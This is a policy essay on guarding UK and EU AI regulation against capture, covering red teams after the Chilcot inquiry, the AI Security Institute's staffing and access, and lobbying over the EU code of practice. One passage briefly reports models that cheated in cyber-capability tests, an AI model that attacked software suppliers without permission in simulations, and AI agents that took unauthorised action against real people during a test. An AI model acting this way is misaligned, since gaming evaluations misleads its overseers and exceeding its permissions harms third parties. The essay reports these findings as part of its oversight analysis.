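The sponsor of a red team has great power over its result. The ministry itself warns that an unscrupulous user can employ a red team for "hatchet jobs". A department under pressure to soften an AI rule could ask six able, honest critics to find everything burdensome in it, and they would give ministers a case for weak rules. To guard against capture in both directions, the sponsor has to ask both who could not afford to comply and who would be left unprotected.

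### Unexamined beliefs and unanswered warnings

The British interest in challenge owes much to Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq war. Presenting its report in July 2016, Chilcot said that policy had rested on flawed intelligence and assessments: "They were not challenged, and they should have been" (*Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, 2016). Officials and intelligence staff had an ingrained belief that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological weapons and was hiding them. Neither the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, nor the officials who made policy ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had any. On 17 March 2003, the day the Cabinet formally decided on the invasion, the committee's chairman was still advising Tony Blair that Iraq had such weapons.

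The Ministry of Defence thinks there is a strong argument that red teaming could have produced a sounder analysis and a better outcome. That is plausible, but nobody can test it. Critics working from the same intelligence might well have shared the belief and expressed it with less confidence. Even this would have helped, since Chilcot also found that ministers had presented the threat with more certainty than the evidence justified.

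Planning for the aftermath of the invasion went wrong for a different reason. Criticism existed, but it did not change the plans enough. Before the invasion, people in government had explicitly identified the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference, regional instability and al-Qaeda activity. Chilcot therefore rejected Blair's claim to the inquiry that nobody could have known the difficulties in advance. Ministers also knew that the American plans were inadequate. The Iraq Inquiry describes a similar pattern during the occupation, when the government frequently revisited its strategy but never substantially changed its approach.

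A red team can help more when analysts have missed a question than when a minister knows the objections and goes ahead anyway to please an ally or an industry. An outsider may ask the missing question, but a second set of critics will probably sway such a minister as little as the first did, unless the minister has to answer the objections in front of someone whose opinion matters to them.

### What changed after Chilcot

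The National Security Adviser's *Learning Lessons from the Iraq Inquiry* (2017) lists 31 actions, including greater use of red teams to test the government's national security strategies. Experienced practitioners would devise their own options or imagine how another country might respond. According to the review, speaking truth to power "remains difficult even today", and officials sometimes censor themselves because they guess what ministers want. Policymakers without technical expertise also find it hard to challenge scientific and security specialists. A civil servant facing an AI developer's engineers is in much the same position. The adviser admitted that lessons from earlier exercises of this kind had been lost or not followed through.

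The government rejected a stronger remedy. In *Lessons still to be learned from the Chilcot inquiry*, the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee proposed that senior officials should be able to ask for a written direction when a minister disregards the proper procedure for a decision. The official could then choose to tell Parliament. A similar procedure already existed for spending that breaches the rules on propriety or value for money. Ministers replied that extending it to policy might create unnecessary antagonism between officials and the Prime Minister. The committee was disappointed and, according to Smulian's *Chilcot lessons* (2018), repeated its call in May 2018. Unlike a red team's private report, a written direction would have created a record of the rejected advice.

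The reforms went further inside the Ministry of Defence. Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), the blog post that the Lords committee cited, describes an office of about 25 people that gives the Defence Secretary independent analysis and challenge. The office had run almost 40 formal red team exercises in two and a half years, along with dozens of informal ones. It had also done rapid reviews on subjects such as Ukraine and collected papers from staff who wanted to offer a different view.

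One of the office's managers wrote, "We make better decisions," but the post doesn't include an example of a decision that changed because of a red team, or a comparison of decisions that had one with similar decisions that did not. The manager concedes that challenge is not always successful. Pollard (2025), in *Ministry of Defence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, confirmed that the office had about thirty staff, would keep running red teams and would not be abolished. Its survival under a new government suggests that ministers of both parties found it useful, which is some evidence in its favour but doesn't show much about how often it changed their minds. A count of its recommendations, and of how many the ministry accepted, would be better evidence and need not reveal any secrets.

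The ministry has also shifted some of its attention from formal teams to a "red team mindset". Its handbook now encourages officials to apply quick critical techniques to their own daily work, because departments often lack the time and staff for separate teams. This is probably better than nothing, but as protection against capture it lacks the main advantage of an outside team, since officials who share an industry's assumptions would be checking their own work for those assumptions.

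There is little sign that the habit had spread far across government by the time of the pandemic. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response* reports that the Covid-19 Inquiry found groupthink among officials, experts and ministers and called it a "systemic flaw". The inquiry wanted all four governments in the UK to use red teams, and the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) reproduces its condition that members come from outside government and the Civil Service. The pandemic is an imperfect test of the Chilcot reforms, which were aimed mainly at national security officials, but pandemic planning is close enough to those officials' work that one would have hoped for more.

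In January 2025 ministers agreed that they needed independent challenge, including red teams. Parallel Parliament (2025) records their plan for eight expert advisory groups to combat groupthink about risks. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) shows that by July expert groups in fields such as behavioural science and essential services had commented on the government's main assessment of national risks. Economists and specialists in vulnerable people were to join the next round. These groups bring in outside knowledge and are supposed to test assumptions, but officials ask them for insights and recommendations, which is a less adversarial task than trying to find flaws in a plan.

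### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Laboratory experiments provide the comparison that the government's record lacks. In 1990 the management scholar Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to attack a proposed plan. In a typical experiment, some participants received an expert's recommendation and others received it with a formal critique. Devil's advocacy produced better decisions than expert advice alone. This supports the idea behind red teams, at least for tasks whose answers researchers can score.

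Criticism seems to work better when the critic believes it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues Keith Brown and John Rogers compared sincere dissenters with assigned devil's advocates in an experiment published in 2001. Groups that faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions, even when compared with groups whose devil's advocate held the view they had been told to argue. In a related experiment from the same year, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think up further arguments for what they already believed. This may be because people find a performance easier to dismiss than a colleague who is visibly taking a risk.

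For an AI rule, this favours choosing critics who actually disagree with the draft, ideally one who thinks it too strict and another who thinks it too weak. That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's preference for outsiders who do not care whether the plan succeeds, because people with strong views on AI regulation are often backed by an employer, a funder or a campaign. A department can require them to declare those interests, but it cannot expect a committed critic to be fully detached as well.

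None of these experiments measured capture. The participants had no careers at stake, and no company stood to gain from their decision, so S, the firm's gain from suppressing a fact in the economic model of the silent official, was zero. The experiments show that criticism can reduce error and conformity in a small group. A department could improve its reasoning this way and still choose the rule that the industry wanted, with better arguments for it.

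### Published opinions and official critics

Britain has also tried public, independent criticism of draft regulation. The Regulatory Policy Committee, a panel of outside experts that ministers appoint, was created in 2009 to review impact assessments, in which departments estimate the costs and benefits of the rules they propose. It published opinions rating the evidence as fit or unfit for purpose, so that Parliament and the public, as well as the department, could see the criticism. In its early years it found a large minority of first submissions unfit. That share later fell, either because departments improved their evidence or because they learned what the reviewers looked for.

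A bad rating embarrasses a department but does not stop a bill. In November 2024 the committee rated the assessments for the Employment Rights Bill unfit overall, and eight of the 23 individual assessments unfit. The bill still became law in December 2025. That is defensible in a democracy, because elected ministers should be able to overrule a panel of experts, and weak evidence for a policy doesn't prove that the policy is bad. But the panel's power then depends on whether anyone holds ministers to account for ignoring it.

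This kind of review is also biased as a safeguard against capture. A department can usually estimate the cost of a safety test to businesses more easily than the value of preventing an accident, so a reviewer who insists on good numbers will tend to notice an expensive rule before a dangerous exemption. The committee could review only what departments submitted, so, like consultation on draft standards, it could easily miss a decision not to regulate.

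The American legal scholars Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz proposed a wider role in *Regulatory Contrarians* (2011). A regulatory contrarian is a person or office attached to a regulator, with some independence from its leaders, whose job is to study and criticise the regulator's work. Contrarians can persuade and publish but cannot make rules. McDonnell and Schwarcz wrote after the 2008 financial crisis and hoped an official critic would make it harder for an agency to drift towards the industry's view or stop asking questions.

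A contrarian with a wide remit does not have to wait for a draft or a sponsor's question, and could ask why a regulator has opened no investigations for two years or why an AI bill has disappeared from the timetable. Such a person could therefore cover capture through weak rules far better than a red team formed to review a document. But because the post is permanent, companies know whom to cultivate. Contrarians also work beside the people they criticise, so a warning about intelligence analysts by Sir Percy Cradock, the historian of the Joint Intelligence Committee, applies to them too. The Iraq Inquiry quotes him as saying that analysts who are too far from policy produce work of little interest to decision-makers, while those who are too close "become courtiers".

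### When the critics share the blind spot

Critics drawn from the same circle as the drafters may miss the same things. Suppose a draft contains a serious flaw, and each of six critics has a 30% chance of spotting it. If they think independently, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole team shares an assumption that hides the flaw, perhaps because all six trained at the same laboratories. The team's chance of finding the flaw falls to 0.5 × 88% = 44%. Doubling the team to 12 raises this only to about 49%. Keeping six members but choosing them more widely, so that the chance of a shared assumption falls to 25%, raises the chance of finding the flaw to 66%.

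These figures are invented, but the effect is general. Beyond a certain point, a department gains more from varying its critics than from adding more of them. This is a problem for AI, where so many experts have ties to developers. The handbook's mixture of experts and intelligent outsiders is a sensible response. A lawyer who has watched drug companies contest safety rules might recognise a tactic that a machine-learning engineer would miss.

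A red team's findings improve a draft rule only if ministers act on them. If the team has a 66% chance of finding the flaw in a draft and ministers act on such findings 30% of the time, the draft improves in about 20% of cases. If ministers acted 60% of the time, it would improve in about 40% of cases, without any change to the team.

Appointing critics independently and requiring the department to answer them in public are meant to improve these two probabilities. A parliamentary committee, or someone else outside the drafting department, could choose the critics and set the question. The department would then have to publish the criticism and its reasons for accepting or rejecting each point before the rule took effect. AI regulators can do this more easily than the armed forces because draft rules are rarely military secrets. They would still have to remove companies' confidential data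 and details that might help an attacker.

Lobbyists can use a red team's objections once they are published. A company facing an expensive test will quote the critic who called it burdensome and ignore the one who called it too weak. The appointing committee may itself be sympathetic to industry, and a minister with a safe majority can publish a feeble answer and proceed anyway. But the answer would remain on the record. If a department rejected a warning about an exemption, and its reason turned out to have come straight from a company's submission, critics would have some of the evidence of causation that accusations of capture usually lack.

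## Training and hiring experts: the UK AI Security Institute

Officials who don't understand a technology have to take companies' word for how it works, or doubt them without being able to say why. They need expertise, but most people who can judge an advanced AI model learned how at a company that builds them, or would like to work for one. In September 2023, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that software engineers were like the scribes of the ancient world, whose letters a king couldn't check, and like guilds with "an incredible amount of power over Governments".

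### Who pays the expert

Governments can train existing officials, hire specialists from industry, borrow them on secondment, or accept fellows paid from outside government. Training looks safest because the officials stay on the public payroll, but a short course won't teach anyone to audit a developer's test results. Specialists from industry can audit them, but hiring them carries the usual revolving-door risks. A seconded expert also has an employer to return to, and that employer often keeps paying their salary.

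Britain has had trouble with secondment before. In 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the four largest accountancy firms for lending staff to the Treasury to advise on tax law and then advising clients on how to use the same law to pay less tax. The arrangement gave expertise to both the Treasury and KPMG's clients, and KPMG's brochures advertised its staff's part in the legislation.

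The Lords committee was worried about an American fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for the specialists through a scientific society, the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The fellowship gave needed help to offices with almost no technical staff, and because the money went through the society, no fellow was on a company's payroll. But the fellows were advising legislators on bills that could bind the sponsors, and any fellow hoping for a career in AI would know which companies those were.

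Two months earlier, Politico had described another scheme, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI that had links to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that Horizon's fellows would promote licences that only the leading companies could get. Outside funders can therefore push for strict rules as well as weak ones. The funding alone does not meet the two-part test for capture in either case.

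### Two weeks of economics

The best evidence that training can be a channel for influence comes from an economics course for American federal judges. The legal scholar Henry Manne ran the two-week course from 1976 to the late 1990s, with money from companies and conservative foundations. The teachers included Milton Friedman, a prominent advocate of free markets, but also Paul Samuelson, who did not share Friedman's free-market views. Almost half of all federal judges attended at some point.

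The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu studied the course's effects in *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022). They compared judges' decisions before and after the course, using published opinions from the federal appeal courts and a million criminal sentences from the trial courts. They used judges who had not attended to check for general trends. These courts assign cases largely at random, so a different mix of cases is unlikely to explain the change.

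After the course, judges used more economic language, gave more conservative verdicts in economic cases, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and favoured laxer antitrust enforcement. They also imposed longer prison sentences. The sponsors had no obvious interest in prison terms, so the judges had probably absorbed a way of thinking about deterrence and were not just returning a favour. Their decisions changed even though federal judges hold office for life, which means that k, the share of a firm's gain that can reach the official, was close to zero.

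This is strong evidence of influence, but someone who believes that American agencies over-regulated in the 1980s will say the course improved the rulings. For AI, the main lesson is that it matters who chooses the syllabus. A course for officials could contain nothing false and still spend nine days on the benefits of AI and one on accidents. Developers who paid for the course wouldn't have to ask for this emphasis, because the organisers could guess what would get it funded again. A government can avoid much of the problem by paying for the course itself, which is cheap, and by having developers' engineers teach alongside people who investigate failures.

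### Hogarth's shares

Britain chose to hire experts. The investor Ian Hogarth led its AI taskforce from June 2023, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. Two months before his appointment, Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". He was unusual among recruits from the industry in wanting governments to restrain it.

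Four of Hogarth's investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology: Anthropic, the open-model company Stability AI, and two smaller firms that worked on AI safety and security, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, along with a stake in the AI company Faculty, which was outside the taskforce's scope. The agreement fixed the price at the level of June 2023, so he gained nothing from events after he took office. He therefore gave up the gains from Anthropic's valuation, which rose several times over in the following year.

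Hogarth also arranged not to profit personally from his Stability AI shares. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information with his outside interests.

Hogarth's portfolio gave him reasons to want stricter rules as well as weaker ones, although people tend to assume that an investor in AI wants weak rules. Expensive safety tests might have helped Anthropic compete with Stability AI, and a rule requiring companies to protect their models from attack might have brought Lakera customers. Selling the shares removed these motives without anyone having to work out which was strongest.

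Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope, except for passive minority stakes held through a fund. These terms dealt well with ownership but, like any such agreement, did not change his friendships, reputation or outlook.

### From the laboratories and back

The testers matter more than the chair for information capture because they examine the models. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford and 23 new researchers joined between October 2023 and February 2024. By May 2024 the technical team had more than 30 members, and the institute had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer,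 Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI.

By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers roughly £65,000 to £145,000, which is generous for the civil service, but leading developers advertised London research posts at well over £200,000, excluding shares. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with attracting top technical people despite the lower pay. Many presumably join because they care about the work, though the experience also raises their market value.

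As Donelan stressed in 2024, the institute does not determine regulation, but its people are close to those who do. Leung also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to shape the government's approach to advanced AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

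The moves to industry that have attracted the most attention were made by politicians and advisers, not testers. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as Prime Minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025 and said he would give his pay to charity. Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI plan, joined Anthropic in 2026. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that Clifford's new job was a lobbying role. She saw a clear conflict of interest in his intention to remain chair of ARIA, a research funder.

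ARIA was also a customer of Anthropic. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that a government department had assessed the conflict and approved controls, including an "ethical wall" between Clifford and ARIA's dealings with the company. The controls lasted five days after MPs began to object. Clifford resigned from ARIA on 7 September, saying he did not want his new job to distract from its work, and Onwurah said that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

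Clifford's resignation ended the overlap between his two jobs, but a person who writes national AI policy may still have a future employer in mind. Nothing suggests that Clifford did, though a register of interests would not have shown it, since registers list what people own and do now. An annual count of how many of the institute's staff leave for each developer would fill part of that gap at almost no cost.

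### Access by invitation

The institute depends on developers for access. Ministers can change its remit by announcement, because it is a directorate inside government and no statute defines its purpose. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when an MP asked that July about giving it statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. It records much the same answer to a peer who asked in October about binding regulatory functions.

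The government made voluntary agreements with developers instead. It announced one with Anthropic when it renamed the institute, and Computer Weekly quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on AI's potential to transform public services. OpenAI signed in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December.

These agreements cover both safety and commerce. OpenAI's agreement covered sharing technical information with the institute, using AI in public services and possible investment in British data centres. Google DeepMind's included plans for an automated laboratory in Britain, and a separate research agreement gave the institute's researchers access to some of the company's models and data. Ministers who want a company to build a data centre and supply software to schools and hospitals have reasons to avoid a public quarrel with it over a test, even if the company makes no threats.

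Companies also help to fund public research on AI safety. City AM's *AI Safety Institute* reported that Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business had joined a British research coalition. In October 2026 the government announced £100 million for a national AI biosecurity laboratory, and according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources. If they contribute the full amount, two-thirds of the combined £300 million would come from companies whose models the government also tests. Much of their contribution may be computing power or access to models instead of cash, but scientists who depend on a supplier to run their experiments will still find it awkward to criticise that supplier.

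The greatest threat to the institute's access so far came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the official aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

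The institute got its access back after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presented the reversal as a sign that Washington had softened towards international work on AI safety. The pressure came from a foreign state, so the episode was not regulatory capture, but it did show that the arrangement has little protection. Testers who know they could lose access to the next model have a reason to be tactful about the current one.

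### Twelve successful attacks

The AI Security Institute can now evaluate advanced models, which Sam Cannicott told the Lords in 2023 only industry could do. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network that the institute built itself. The institute had consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer security specialists. The network had stronger defences than the one Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had beaten in April, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

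Both models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This result supports a true success rate of at least about 78% under the same conditions, because a model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

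Those conditions favoured the attacker. The institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal using the public version against a well-guarded company would face a harder task. Still, a government that knows this much about a model can ask its developer much better questions than Donelan's officials could in 2023. The institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so it can also compare companies, which no company can easily do itself.

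The test is clearer evidence of the institute's competence than of its independence. OpenAI had already said that it could not rule out its own "Critical" rating for Astra. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The institute's result supported the rating, and a powerful cyber model may even be good publicity for the company. An evaluator who agrees with a company may be entirely independent of it, but agreement can't demonstrate this.

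A better sign is that the institute publishes findings that embarrass developers or itself. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that models cheated in all of its tests of cyber capability. In September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It also disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its own tests, and then published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had done so. Officials anxious to please developers or protect themselves would probably have withheld some of these findings.

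The public still can't see what the institute decides not to publish or which tests a developer declines, and a bad result does not oblige a company to do anything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public assessment differs from the company's. Parliament has also had difficulty getting information. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. That may have been disorganisation, but a body that depends on companies for access and doesn't have to report to Parliament on a fixed schedule could easily come to treat the companies as more important than Parliament.

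### Patent examiners, SEC lawyers and bank regulators

No study has yet measured how the revolving door affects AI oversight, so the evidence comes from other agencies, and it conflicts. Many examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office later join the law firms that file applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann matched examiners' decisions to their later employers and found that the examiners had been more lenient toward those firms while still in office.

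Patent examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of the leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The additional patents also seem to have been worse, since later inventors cited them less. The weaker patents and the timing don't fit well with the innocent explanation that examiners join firms whose applications are unusually good.

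By contrast, lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, had on average been tougher if they later joined firms that defend companies accused of misleading accounting, apparently because law firms want people who have shown that they can win. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal (2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. In Washington, however, there were some signs of leniency.

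David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used a large collection of public CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. They found that more people moved both into and out of regulatory jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks had been rewarding leniency with jobs, one would expect more regulators to leave when enforcement was weak. Lucca and colleagues thought "regulatory schooling" was a better explanation, in which banks hire former regulators because they understand the rules.

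But officials whose value depends on understanding complicated rules gain when the rules become more complicated. Large banks can afford to hire these officials and small ones often can't, so this incentive could lead to capture through strict rules, even if no regulator is lenient with a bank. The study also found that more regulators left during booms and that better-educated regulators stayed for shorter periods, which is worrying for any government trying to keep AI researchers in 2026.

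The difference between the patent office and the SEC probably has much to do with what a future employer can see. A patent examiner makes thousands of discretionary decisions, and outsiders can hardly tell a generous one from a correct one. An SEC trial lawyer works in public against a skilled opponent. The AI Security Institute does both kinds of work. A published attack on a well-defended network shows every laboratory how skilled the testers are, while a private discussion about whether a flaw is serious enough to mention in the report looks more like a patent examiner's decision.

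### Pay, waiting periods and a right of access

Suppose a tester earns £100,000 a year, could earn £300,000 at a developer, and expects to spend the next four years there if she gets an offer. The offer is worth an extra £800,000 to her. If going easy on the company raises her chance of an offer from 20% to 30%, leniency adds £80,000 (0.1 × £800,000) to her expected earnings. If the company instead hires for demonstrated skill, and being thorough raises her chance from 20% to 30%, she has the same £80,000 incentive to be thorough.

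Raising her public salary to £150,000 would reduce the value of the offer to £600,000 and the motive to £60,000. A one-year ban on joining the developer would have the same effect if she spent that year in another public job at her old salary. Either measure helps in an office that resembles the patent office, but in one that resembles the SEC, both also weaken a reason to do good work. Higher pay attracts and keeps people, while a ban makes the job less attractive to potential applicants.

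Long bans are a particular problem in AI because knowledge goes out of date quickly. The institute's hardest test in December would have been far too difficult for any model it had tested in April. A researcher kept out of the laboratories for two years would return to find the field much changed, and many would refuse the public job on those terms. Narrower rules seem better. The government could stop testers from joining a company whose model they had assessed in the past six months, and bar them for longer from lobbying former colleagues. Advisers and senior officials need a longer wait because they influence policy for the whole industry and their technical skills go out of date more slowly. None of the studies of patent examiners, SEC lawyers or bank regulators tested a waiting period, so the right length is unknown.

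A legal right of access would probably protect the institute's independence more than any of these measures. A statute could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, which could stop a developer from withholding its next model after an unwelcome report. Its force would depend on how much companies wanted to sell there. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. A British statute would also not stop an American president from telling developers to refuse access.

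Parliament would also have to give the institute a duty to publish. Otherwise, testers with guaranteed access could still soften their findings in private, and the evidence from the patent office is most discouraging on this point. The law could exempt trade secrets while requiring the institute to name each model it tested, report what it found, and name any company that refused access.

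## Outside comment on draft rules: the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The Lords committee wanted British officials to publish proposed standards and benchmarks for consultation. The EU has done this for foundation models on a scale Britain has not approached. Between September 2024 and July 2025, 13 independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice while more than a thousand participants commented on their drafts. The companies that would have to follow the code also met separately with the drafters.

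The EU's AI Act states the duties of developers of general-purpose models only in broad terms, and the code fills in the details. Developers must have a policy for obeying copyright law and must document their models, though many open models are exempt from the documentation requirement. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which arise from the highest capabilities and could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

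Developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code. According to the European Commission, developers that sign can demonstrate compliance by following the code, and officials then focus on checking that they do. Developers that refuse to sign have to demonstrate compliance some other way. The code therefore has much of the practical force of regulation, and a company that managed to weaken it might gain almost as much as it would from weakening the Act.

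### Three drafts in four months

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, called for participants on 30 July 2024 and opened a consultation that drew 427 submissions. It then appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the text, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists "absence of financial interests" among the reasons for choosing them. They ran four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk.

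Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online plenary on 30 September. They came from AI developers, businesses that build on other companies' models, universities, campaign groups, and bodies representing authors and publishers. CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements* notes that developers and the other participants already disagreed.

The chairs published their first draft on 14 November and gave participants two weeks to comment. The second draft came out on 19 December with a deadline of 15 January, so much of the comment period fell over Christmas. The third came out on 11 March 2025, and participants had 19 days to comment. The first draft attracted 354 submissions and the second 336. By the end the Commission had counted over 1,600 submissions and 40 workshops.

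Few governments have consulted so widely on technical rules for AI, but the timetable made the comments hard to use. The chairs had 21 days between the close of comments on the first draft and the publication of the second. Reading all 354 submissions in that time meant getting through about 17 a day, some of them long, while also rewriting the text. In their opening statement to the second draft, published by the European Commission, the chairs blamed the short timeframe and said they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details.

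### Who met the chairs

On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the process. It draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. It reports that the AI Office invited model developers to dedicated workshops with the chairs, and that 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited.

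The other 350 or so organisations had much less access. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. During the meetings they could not speak or type comments, only react with emojis. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and never got one, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

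Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone could take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This second claim is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which says that developers would attend dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

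The Commission had given a better defence before the complaint. It said developers were the "main addressees" of the code, so they needed to discuss its content directly with the people writing it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the law supports this, because the AI Act gives developers the leading role in drawing up the code and other groups only a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the process could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all. Drafters who have never tested a large model also need to hear from somebody who has, or the code may require a test that nobody can run.

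This argument justifies separate meetings, but not keeping other participants uninformed about them. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) promised summary minutes to everyone in the plenary, but the campaigners' sources said they never received them. The first workshop took place on 23 October, three weeks before anyone else saw a draft, and the Commission said the first draft built on both the workshop and the public consultation. Developers could therefore influence which issues the draft covered, while most others could only react to it. Wei and colleagues' experts mentioned this kind of influence, agenda-setting, most often.

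Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers. They did outnumber developers, but a large group whose members can only send emoji does not obviously have more influence than a small one that can talk to the chair.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to help run the process: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with most of the large American developers, and CEPS's paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), the two groups complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

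Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and gathered questions, but also reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising matters for information capture because chairs who have to deal with 17 submissions a day will rely on summaries, and a summariser can unintentionally leave out an objection.

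### Discrimination, outside evaluators and copyright

Access is only a means of influence, so changes to the text are a better test of it. The campaigners published when the third draft was the latest version. The final code of 10 July 2025 differs from that draft in several places, and some of the changes favour the campaigners' side.

| Duty | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
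|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Optional in most cases | Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not on the fixed list |
| Have outsiders evaluate the most advanced models | Compulsory | Compulsory, with exceptions | Compulsory, with exceptions |
| Check datasets obtained from others for copyright problems | "Due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to get information | No such measure |

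The discrimination clause is the campaigners' strongest case. Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the compulsory risks to the optional ones. The third draft made the change. The campaigners concluded that the two rivals had coordinated, though both might have copied the language from a trade association.

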